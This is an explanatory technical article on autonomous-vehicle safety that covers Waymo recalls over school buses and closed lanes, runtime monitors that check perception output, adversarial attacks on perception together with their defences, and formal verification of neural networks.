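Waymo claims its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before hitting her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also quotes the company's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The NTSB is still investigating, but if Waymo's account is right, the rule "if a pedestrian is crossing, stop" began to apply too late to prevent the collision. The more relevant duty is to be careful where visibility is limited, which is one of the two RSS rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out as too vague to formalise. The federal regulator is examining how the car was designed to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits there.

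### When robotaxis broke the law

#### School buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation. NHTSA does not attribute the incident to perception in that document.

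In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a software release had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After a car stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritised moving out of the way over remaining stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

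The report therefore attributes the violations to prediction and the ranking of two duties. The cars had already begun to yield to the buses, so they had presumably recognised the buses. A formal rule can catch this kind of violation. A monitor with the rule "if a school bus has its red lights flashing, remain stopped" would have flagged these cars as long as perception kept registering the lights. Waymo wrote the report's explanation itself, as manufacturers do in recall reports, and NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the remedy worked.

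Waymo had updated all the vehicles by 17 November, but Austin's school district continued to record violations. An incident there on 12 January 2026 shows how a false label can defeat a correct rule. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

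With that answer in the perceived state, the condition of the school-bus rule is false, so a monitor would find no violation. But a human supplied the false label. The car had stopped correctly on its own and might have stayed stopped if nobody had replied. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

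Recognition errors may have contributed to some of the failures to stop for school buses. Waymo met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). This suggests the company wanted to know whether its cars could interpret the buses' lights, but it isn't an official finding. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and the regulator still has to establish their causes (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

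#### Closed freeway lanes

The official record does mention recognition in a second recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. If the perceived state omits a closure, the rule "do not enter a closed road" passes because there is no closure to check, just as the pedestrian rule does when the pedestrian is missing.

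The cause of the next incidents is less clear. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A monitor could have detected the violation if the cars recognised the closure but ranked it too low, but would have reported nothing if they didn't recognise it. The first problem requires a better ranking, and the second requires better perception. Waymo's update addressed both, and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone.

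Nothing in these records suggests that anyone deceived the cars on purpose. The update apparently didn't end the problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports another recall in November, after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final remedy at that point and kept its cars off freeways, a restriction that works even if a car can't recognise a closed lane.

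## Rules that test what perception reports

Driving rules assume the perceived state is correct, but engineers can also write rules that test it. For example, a pedestrian in the middle of the camera image must not vanish from one frame to the next. If the list of detected objects breaks this rule, perception has probably made a mistake, and a monitor can detect the violation without a record of the true state.

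*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) uses the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian, to show why such rules are needed. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on a single class, so the car couldn't predict the pedestrian's path.

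### A logic for lists of objects

Signal temporal logic (STL) suits a fixed set of signals, such as one gap and one speed, but a perception module reports a list of objects whose length changes from frame to frame. To write a rule about "every pedestrian on the list" in STL, an engineer would need a separate signal for each pedestrian and would have to know the number of pedestrians in advance.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues designed for this purpose, can refer to "every object in this frame" (∀) and "some object in this frame" (∃). It can also look up an object's tracking number, its class, the detector's confidence in that class, and its bounding box. A rule against vanishing and changing class could then read:

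G ∀a@t ( clear(a) ⇒ X ∃b ( b = a ∧ class(b) = class(a) ) )

X means "in the next frame". Whenever an object a is clearly visible, the next frame must contain an object b with the same tracking number and class. An object is clearly visible, written clear(a), if the detector's confidence is above 0.8 and the object's box is not close to the edge of the image, where objects can legitimately leave the picture.

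The symbol @t stores the frame in which the rule selects object a. Without it, class(a) would refer to a's class in the next frame, so the rule would compare the new label with itself and never find a change. The last frame of a recording has no successor, so under a strict reading of "next", any clearly visible object in it would break the rule. STPL has a weaker "next" that lets the last frame pass.

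### Five frames with a cyclist

The table shows five consecutive frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from an example that Hekmatnejad and colleagues took from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Each entry gives the class the detector reported and its confidence.

| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car, 0.88 | cyclist, 0.75 | pedestrian, 0.63 | pedestrian, 0.64 | – |
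| 1 | car, 0.88 | cyclist, 0.57 | pedestrian, 0.64 | – | – |
| 2 | car, 0.89 | pedestrian, 0.65 | pedestrian, 0.64 | – | – |
| 3 | car, 0.92 | cyclist, 0.59 | pedestrian, 0.72 | car, 0.58 | pedestrian, 0.76 |
| 4 | car, 0.91 | pedestrian, 0.80 | – | – | – |

Without the condition clear(a), these frames break the rule seven times. Object 2 changes class three times, object 4 vanishes twice, and objects 3 and 5 vanish once each. With the condition, the frames never break the rule, because only the car has a confidence above 0.8 and it is stable. The condition, meant to prevent false alarms, here exempts every mistake because the detector had low confidence whenever it was wrong. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also count all these objects as close to the edge, so their own rule about vanishing objects holds only because it applies to none of them.

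Some of the seven violations are tracking errors. In frame 0, object 4 is a pedestrian whose box runs from 861 to 954 pixels across the image. In frame 1, a pedestrian numbered 3 occupies almost the same place, from 877 to 972 pixels. This is presumably the same person, so the pedestrian did not vanish. The original object 3 had a box inside the cyclist's box, so the detector had probably reported the rider twice. That object did vanish, but the rule misses it because another pedestrian now has the number 3.

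STPL normally assumes that the tracking numbers are correct. Where they aren't, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest looking for an object of the same class whose box overlaps the tracked object's earlier box. This makes the rule longer and slower to check, and the method works only if the camera takes pictures often enough for the boxes to overlap.

#### Errors in the training data

A parked van can hide a pedestrian, so a practical rule needs an exception for objects that pass behind others. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote such a rule and applied it to KITTI's own labels, which developers use to train and test perception systems. In 17 of the 21 recordings, they found objects whose "largely occluded" labels were inconsistent with the other labels. In one recording of 390 images, their tool found three such cars in less than two seconds. These findings are useful for correcting the dataset,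 but they don't show how often the rule would catch a mistake by a working perception system.

The time needed for a check depends heavily on the rule. Checking 200 frames with up to 24 objects each on a laptop took 0.008 seconds for a rule that keeps every box within a fixed area, 47 seconds for the occlusion rule, and 63.5 seconds for a rule that requires every box to stay exactly the same. At 25 frames per second, 200 frames are eight seconds of driving, so the slower rules are suitable only for recordings. Doubling the objects per frame from 20 to 40 also made the occlusion rule, which compares up to three objects at a time, about eight times slower to check.

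### Checking the list while driving

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues built a monitor for a closely related logic in *PerceMon* (2021). It checks each frame as it arrives. They tried it with two rules. The first requires any object detected with confidence above 0.8, and away from the edge of the image, to have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The second requires an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%.

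The first rule checks whether each object in the current frame was also in the previous one, so it detects objects that appear suddenly. If a pedestrian vanishes, this rule can raise an alarm only if the pedestrian reappears. A rule that checks whether each object in the previous frame is still in the current one would fix this. Sudden appearances can also be real. The girl whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica came out from between two cars, and a car that dismissed such a detection as an error would be more dangerous than one without the rule.

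The second rule should catch the swapped tracking number in the KITTI example, because the two boxes numbered 3 don't overlap. But the printed formula requires only that "if it has the same number, the boxes overlap" be true of *some* object. This is true of any object with a different number, so the formula passes whenever the frame contains one. Replacing "some object" with "every object" would fix the formula.

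Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor on two scenes in the CARLA simulator, with a standard detector and tracker. In one, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out. They report how fast the monitor was, but not how many perception errors it caught. It took 0.007 milliseconds per frame with two objects and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough to keep up with a camera, although a busy junction may have many more than ten objects.

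### Motion that doesn't fit the label

A rule against changing labels can't detect an attack that makes the detector give the same wrong label in every frame, but the object's movement may still contradict that label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks for this contradiction. A recurrent neural network predicts the object's class from the sequence of its bounding boxes alone. If a printed pattern makes the detector report a car as a pedestrian, the boxes still grow and shift like a car's, so the network's prediction differs from the detector's label and PercepGuard raises an alarm.

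Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world experiments with displayed and projected patterns. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, independently tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were made to look like pedestrians to the detector, and the results were less favourable. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, while the competing defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect method scores 1.

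*FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-based tracking, cites PercepGuard's original detection rate of 99% with 5% false alarms, but found that PercepGuard detected one variant of the study's own attack only 2.8% of the time. If half the sequences were attacks, the original rates would give an F1 score of about 0.97, well above the independent result.

Even the original figures would be impractical on the road. If one tracked object in 10,000 were under attack, a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for every real one. A car that braked at each alarm would be unusable, so the check would need a much lower false alarm rate or support from other evidence.

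The check also has no wrong label to detect when only an object's position is wrong. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports tests in which the attack shifted the bounding boxes slightly and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. For the safe-distance rule, such shifts may matter more than a wrong label.

In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) went on to check an object by its estimated components. They report that attackers who adapt to this check need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. This makes an attack harder and probably easier to notice, but doesn't rule it out.

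### When two sources disagree

Comparing perception output with a second source of information can expose errors that look plausible over time. STPL can express such a comparison as a rule, for instance that the three-dimensional box around every detected car must contain at least one LiDAR point. A car that appears only in the camera image would break this rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add an exception for cars hidden behind others, because a good tracker may keep tracking a car that its sensors can't currently detect.

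The two sources can also be two networks that process the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector, which draws boxes, with an instance segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. If the detector misses a pedestrian that the segmentation network marks, the results conflict. The method needs no examples of attacks and no additional training, and many vehicles already run both kinds of network. But both networks receive the altered image, so an attacker can try to deceive them together. With a separate sensor, the attacker would at least have to interfere with a second signal.

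A disagreement between sources doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) separate fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which finds the faulty part. They represent the available tests in a diagnostic graph and give algorithms that infer the fault from the test results. Suppose the camera places the car ahead at 49 metres, while radar and LiDAR both place it at 35. Both tests that compare the camera with another sensor fail, and the test that compares radar with LiDAR passes, so the camera is probably at fault.

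With three sources, this reasoning can identify one faulty source. But if an attacker makes the camera and the LiDAR agree on 49 metres, it wrongly identifies the radar as the faulty source, when only the radar is correct. The attack by Hallyburton and others, described in the previous section, kept false LiDAR data consistent with the camera image in this way.

### Using what people know about signs

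Traffic signs barely move relative to the road, so their motion is of little use for checking them, but they have standard shapes and texts. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), known as KEMLP, uses this knowledge to combine a sign classifier with other models. One rule might be that a stop sign is octagonal, and another that a sign reading "STOP" is a stop sign. Each rule has a weight, so it counts as evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

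Suppose stickers make the main classifier report a speed-limit sign, with a weight of 2. A shape detector finds an octagon and a text reader finds the word "STOP", and each finding adds 1.5 to the weight for "stop sign". The totals are then 3 for "stop sign" and 2 for "speed limit", which a standard model converts to a probability of about 73% for the stop sign. Without the two rules about shape and text, the car would have used the classifier's result.

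The weights depend on how often the designer expects attacks. A designer who expects few will trust the main classifier more, since it is usually the most accurate model on normal signs. KEMLP expresses this expectation as a number, which was set to one half in the reported comparison. The pipeline was tested against physical attacks on stop signs, small digital changes, several unfamiliar attacks and ordinary image damage, and its reported accuracy under attack was higher than that of two established defences.

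The tests that gave the attacker full knowledge of a network covered only the main classifier. In the attacks on the whole pipeline, the attacker worked from an imitation of it. A harder test would give the attacker full access to the classifier, the shape detector and the text reader, so that the attacker could look for a change that deceives all three.

The knowledge also has to distinguish between the signs in question. The octagon is a good clue because few other signs have that shape. In Germany, a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign are both round with a red border, so a rule about shape wouldn't help a car that reads 30 as 80. A rule that compares the sign with the speed limit on a map might help, if the map is up to date.

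Later work extends the idea from signs to other objects. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects. It aims to make defences more robust while keeping them fast enough for a moving vehicle.

### Monitors that work on learned representations

All the rules so far need a list of objects. An end-to-end vehicle may not produce one, and a detector added to supply it is another component that can fail. Two papers from 2026 instead evaluate temporal rules on the numbers that a neural network computes from an image.

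*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding for these numbers, which is a list of values that a pretrained network assigns to an image so that similar scenes receive similar values. To refer to "a pedestrian on the crossing", an engineer supplies reference images and doesn't need to define what a pedestrian looks like. The statement counts as true when the current image's embedding is close enough to the embedding of one of the reference images.

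The worked example tests the rule "the gripper is always empty" on a robot gripper. In four successive images, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the rule fails at the fourth image, by about 0.02. The experiments cover robot navigation and manipulation, not road vehicles. On a road, the method's success would depend on whether the network places dangerous and harmless scenes far enough apart, since a child beside the kerb and a child just past it may look very similar.

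In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep the usual quantities, such as distance and speed, but train a network to estimate satisfaction margins from recent images. One version estimates the current margin of each basic statement and builds up a history of these estimates as the car drives. The other directly estimates margins for a fixed set of temporal statements, such as "the gap was at least 40 metres throughout the last five seconds". On a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the first version gave tighter bounds over short periods, while the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones.

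Engineers can then combine the basic statements with "and" and "or" into new rules without retraining the network. This works because combining margins doesn't enlarge their errors. If every basic estimate is within 3 metres of the truth, the combined margin is too.

#### What the statistical guarantee assumes

Both papers use conformal prediction, which turns errors measured on old data into a guarantee for new data. Suppose engineers have 99 test drives for which they know the true margins. For each drive, they record the network's largest overestimate of the margin. If the 95th smallest of these 99 numbers is 3 metres, the monitor subtracts 3 metres from every future estimate, so an estimated margin of +4 metres becomes a lower bound of +1 metre.

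The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 drives, including the new one, by their largest overestimate. If the new drive is of the same kind as the old ones, its largest overestimate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the bound holds throughout the drive. Hoxha and colleagues found that the bounds also held as often as guaranteed on recordings from Waymo cars.

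The argument requires the drives to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they come from the same distribution and their order doesn't matter. Someone who alters a scene to produce a large error breaks this assumption, because the attacked drive is no longer equally likely to take any place when the drives are ranked by error. The attacker has chosen it to rank last. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold under attack, even though the proof is correct. Engineers could include attacked drives among the 99, but the bound would then cover only attacks of the same kind, at the same frequency.

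The guarantee is also an average over drives, so a monitor that is right on 95% of them could still fail on every drive in heavy rain if such drives are rare enough.

A third monitor uses no explicit rules. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, argue that formulas such as those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) cover only the conflicts someone has specified. They trained a network to predict collisions from the messages between a vehicle's modules. In simulation, at a 5% false alarm rate, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous moments than the best alternative, with a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. Such a monitor may detect when planning and perception fit together badly. But it relies on the object list that perception supplies, so its input lacks any pedestrian missing from that list.

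### Can a broken driving rule reveal an attack?

Driving obligations offer another possible test. If the perceived state shows a vehicle breaking a rule, either the vehicle broke the rule or the perceived state is wrong. The violation is weaker evidence of an attack if honest drivers often break that rule.

Many drivers in Maierhofer and colleagues' highway recordings followed too closely, so a report of a tailgating car is not evidence of a perception error. But no recorded driver reversed, so if a car's perception module reports a vehicle reversing on the highway, an error is a serious possibility. Ignoring the report would still be reckless, because a real wrong-way driver is extremely dangerous.

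Obligations are more useful when the car can evaluate them on data from two sources. In the RSS example, the required gap is 40.4 metres. Suppose the true gap is 35 metres, and an attack makes the camera report 43, in line with the average errors that Chen and colleagues measured. The rule passes by 2.6 metres on the camera's figure and fails by 5.4 metres on the radar's. At a true gap of 70 metres, the rule would pass on both figures despite a similar error. Comparing verdicts therefore ignores many sensor disagreements that do not affect the car's duties, which should reduce false alarms.

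The FORESEEN project applies formal properties to attacks on vehicle platoons, groups of vehicles that follow each other closely and coordinate by radio. One suitable property might be that the speed announced by the vehicle ahead always agrees with the measured change in the gap. If both vehicles give their speed as 25 metres per second, but the follower's radar shows the gap shrinking from 15 to 13 metres in a second, one of the reports is false. The property doesn't distinguish an attack from a broken speed sensor, but the follower should probably distrust the announced speed in either case.

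More sophisticated attackers send false trajectories that stay within a vehicle's physical limits and fit the flow of traffic. Some of these trajectories still break the usual rules for following another car, and a monitor for those rules could detect them. An attacker who knows the rules can evade the monitor by making the false vehicle obey them.

Two sources can also conflict without an attack, as in the Austin school bus incident. A rule that compared the remote assistant's answer with the car's detection of the flashing lights could have raised an alarm, assuming the car still detected them.

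No comparison helps when all the sources are wrong in the same way. Suppose an attacker hides a pedestrian from every sensor before the car has detected anyone. The pedestrian never appears on the list, so no one disappears from it, no label changes and no movement looks wrong. The sensors all report an empty crossing, and the car meets all its obligations in the perceived state while driving towards the pedestrian.

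## Proving that a perception network resists small changes

A monitor can detect a perception error only after it has happened. Before the car drives, engineers can also try to prove that no change to a particular image, up to a certain size, will alter the perception network's result. Researchers call this property local robustness.

Suppose a network computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. It is locally robust at an image x₀, for a permitted change ε, if

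for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c

Here xᵢ is one pixel value, f_j(x) is the score for class j, and c is the network's answer for x₀. Each pixel may change independently, so the definition covers both random noise and the worst change an attacker could calculate.

### A classifier simple enough to check by hand

A linear classifier might distinguish only stop signs from speed-limit signs. It multiplies each pixel value, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, it classifies the image as a stop sign. The absolute values of its weights sum to 10, and the total for one photograph is 0.6.

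If each pixel can change by at most 0.05, the most harmful change darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. This lowers the total by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1, so no permitted change can flip the answer. If each pixel can change by 0.07, the total could fall by 0.7 to −0.1 and the answer might flip, though it might not, because a pixel that is already black can't get darker. The proof works as long as each pixel changes by less than 0.06.

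This multiplication covers infinitely many images, which testing cannot do. Random changes do much less harm than the worst possible change because they mostly cancel out. With 10,000 pixels of equal weight, random changes of plus or minus 0.05 typically move the total by about 0.005, a hundredth of the worst case. This may be why random noise had little effect on the distance estimates that Chen and colleagues measured.

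### Deep networks

In a deep network, most neurons pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so a pixel's effect depends on which neurons are active, which makes it difficult to bound. For example, suppose one pixel changes by t, where t is between −0.05 and 0.05. Two neurons compute max(0, 10t) and max(0, −10t), and the score lead is 0.6 minus the sum of their outputs. Only one neuron can be active at a time, so the lead never falls below 0.1.

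Bound propagation calculates the possible range of each neuron, layer by layer. In its simplest form, it gives each neuron a range of 0 to 0.5, so the calculated lower bound on the lead is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4. The proof fails although no attack exists, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 0.5 at once, which can't happen.

Better methods bound each neuron with a straight line. The first neuron never exceeds 5t + 0.25 and the second never exceeds −5t + 0.25. Their sum is at most 0.5 because t cancels out, so the lead is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The lines are still imprecise, since at t = 0 each gives a bound of 0.25 when the neuron's real output is 0. Over many layers, such gaps can add up until the proof fails.

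A verifier can then split the problem by the sign of t. The second neuron is zero when t is positive, and the first is zero when t is negative. In both cases, even the simple ranges give a lead of at least 0.1. This method is called branch and bound.

Constraint solvers also split the problem into cases. They express the network, the allowed changes to an image and a wrong answer as constraints, then search for an image that satisfies them all. Any such image is an attack, and if none exists, the network is robust to those changes. Once the solver fixes which neurons are active, the constraints are linear and easy to solve. However, 20 unfixed neurons allow more than a million combinations, and a deep network can have thousands of such neurons. The solver may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or an attack.

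### Traffic signs and object detection

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current verifiers perform on shared problems. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

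The traffic-sign benchmark contains three networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, trained on German signs. They are binarised, meaning that many of their values can only be −1 or +1, which makes them suitable for a car's limited hardware. The most accurate one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. For each network, the benchmark's designers chose three images at random and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This gave 45 problems, each with a limit of 480 seconds.

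No verifier proved that a network resisted the change in any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found attacks for 36 of them and left nine undecided. It found 34 of the attacks in less than six seconds each, and the other two in 246 and 316 seconds. The order of the results suggests that the problems for each image run from the smallest change to the largest. If so, a change of 1 was enough to fool a network on one of the nine images, a change of 3 on eight, and a change of 5, which is 2% of the brightness range, on all nine.

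The results for object detection look much better. The network is a reduced version of YOLOv2, a predecessor of YOLOv8, and its designers trained it on attacked images. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and proposes 845 boxes for each. Each problem was to prove that the network still assigns the same object to at least one box with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems (92%), and nobody found an attack on the other six. The time limit averaged five minutes per problem.

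The two results aren't directly comparable. Training on attacked images probably helped the detector, and binarised neurons are hard to bound because they jump from −1 to +1. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the permitted change for the detector, so the 92% doesn't show how much disturbance it can withstand. The property is also weaker than a driver would want, because it prevents an attacker from hiding an object but not from adding false ones. A full-HD camera image also has more than 700 times as many pixels.

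The detector results also show that a failed proof is weak evidence that an attack exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved robustness in only 8 of the 72 problems. At least 58 of its 64 failures were on images for which no permitted attack exists.

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider most state-of-the-art networks too large to verify, since they can have billions of parameters. But parameter count isn't the only obstacle. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Fifteen proofs took less than 30 seconds each, and the other three about 18 minutes each. Some of these problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided.

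#### Mistakes by the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs that can be wrong. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs, while two other tools each submitted 17 attacks. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both a claimed proof and an attack. The organisers penalised nobody, presumably because of their rule on rounding errors. Under this rule, an attack that succeeds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but doesn't refute a proof.

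Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on two vision transformers, taking about a second each, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may use a better method, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof because its designers had removed most images with known attacks. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Such proofs seem more important now that AI can write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. The organisers list no incorrect answers from it, but a manufacturer would presumably want stronger evidence.

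### A parking agent

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the constraint solver Marabou to a network that parks a simulated car. The network receives 61 LiDAR distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five time steps, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. It parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

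The researchers took three situations from successful runs and defined two dangerous commands for each. With cars on both sides of the parking space, for example, the network must not accelerate hard while steering sharply left or right. Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of the six commands. However, each check seems to have used a single recorded input. The network has only one output for a given input, so running it once would have given the same answer.

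They then added random noise to the LiDAR data and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one test, the network gave the dangerous command in 11% of cases. With stronger noise, it often kept the car stationary, which is usually the safer mistake.

These tests check only sampled inputs, so they don't prove that every input within a range is safe. Even 1,000 runs without a violation would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such noisy inputs are dangerous, and an attacker needs just one. Bellotti and colleagues could use Marabou to check the whole range by letting all 305 LiDAR values vary within it and searching for any combination that leads to the dangerous command, but they leave this to future work. They don't report the network's size or Marabou's run times, so it is hard to judge whether this check would be feasible.

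### What provable robustness costs

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the classification. The competition report gives figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

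| Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Tolerating larger changes thus makes the network much worse at classifying unaltered images. A car that misclassified 43% of them would be useless, however robust its correct answers were. A wider network didn't solve the problem. For changes of 2/255, its ordinary accuracy rose to 85.4%, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3%, partly because the verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14% of the images.

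### Stickers and other patches

The proofs described so far cover small changes to every pixel, but a sticker changes a few pixels completely. A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a pixel value by almost 255, while the traffic-sign benchmark allowed a change of at most 15. Certified patch defences instead assume a limit on the size of the altered area, and guarantee the network's answer for any patch within that limit, whatever it looks like and wherever it is.

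One design classifies an image from one narrow strip at a time. Suppose the image is 64 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide. A strip can start at any of the 64 columns, wrapping around at the right edge, so there are 64 strips and each gives one vote. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps at most 8 strips, so it can change at most 8 votes. If "stop sign" has 45 votes and the runner-up has 15, an attack can at worst narrow the result to 37 to 23, and the answer is still "stop sign".

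With these votes, the guarantee holds for any patch up to 11 pixels wide. A patch of that width can touch 14 strips and reduce the result to 31 to 29. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the image, an 11-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker about 10 centimetres wide.

The classifier has to run 64 times and recognise the sign from a sixteenth of the image each time. This may work for a stop sign, which has a distinctive colour. German signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ only in their first digit, so most strips would not help to tell them apart, and the winning class's lead would probably be too small for a guarantee.

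Another design covers part of the image with a mask and classifies the rest, which usually preserves more information. It tries enough mask positions that at least one hides the whole patch. If the network classifies every masked image the same way, its answer must be the one it gives when the patch is hidden. If the answers differ, the defence adds a second mask to each image that produced a minority answer. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same for every position of the second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

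The defence guarantees the right answer if the network classifies the original image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, a developer has to check 666 masked images for every original, including those where both masks are in the same position. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than assumed, or if an attacker uses several patches when the developer planned for one.

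### Lighting, rotation and camera movement

Many ordinary changes alter the whole image by more than a proof can allow if it lets each pixel vary independently. A passing cloud, for example, may make every pixel 20% darker. But the pixels then change together, and a proof that uses this fact can cover larger changes.

Suppose the weighted pixels in the linear classifier above contribute 1.0 to the total and the constant contributes −0.4. Dimming the image by 20% reduces the pixels' contribution to 0.8, so the total falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the answer stays the same. Some pixels may have changed by 0.2, over three times the limit of 0.06 for independent changes. The verifier can treat brightness as the only input that varies, and it can treat the angle of a rotation the same way.

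The competition included three benchmarks on changes of this kind. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, which nobody surpassed on any of them.

| What varies | Network size (million parameters) | Proved | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 0.5–7.4 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Slant of a handwritten digit | 0.3–0.9 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle, and its surroundings | 0.5–68 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

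The high success rate for camera movement is less impressive because the permitted movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 0.01 millimetres in half a microsecond. The benchmark also simplifies the problem by recording the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, then letting all pixels vary independently within those limits. A proof that covers every image within the limits is valid for the real movement, but many of those images could not be produced by any camera movement, so larger movements quickly become hard to verify.

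For the slanted digits, a neural network generates the altered images, and the verifier examines this generator together with the classifier. The same method can represent changes that are hard to describe with a formula, such as rain. The proof then covers only the rain that the generator produces, which may differ from real rain.

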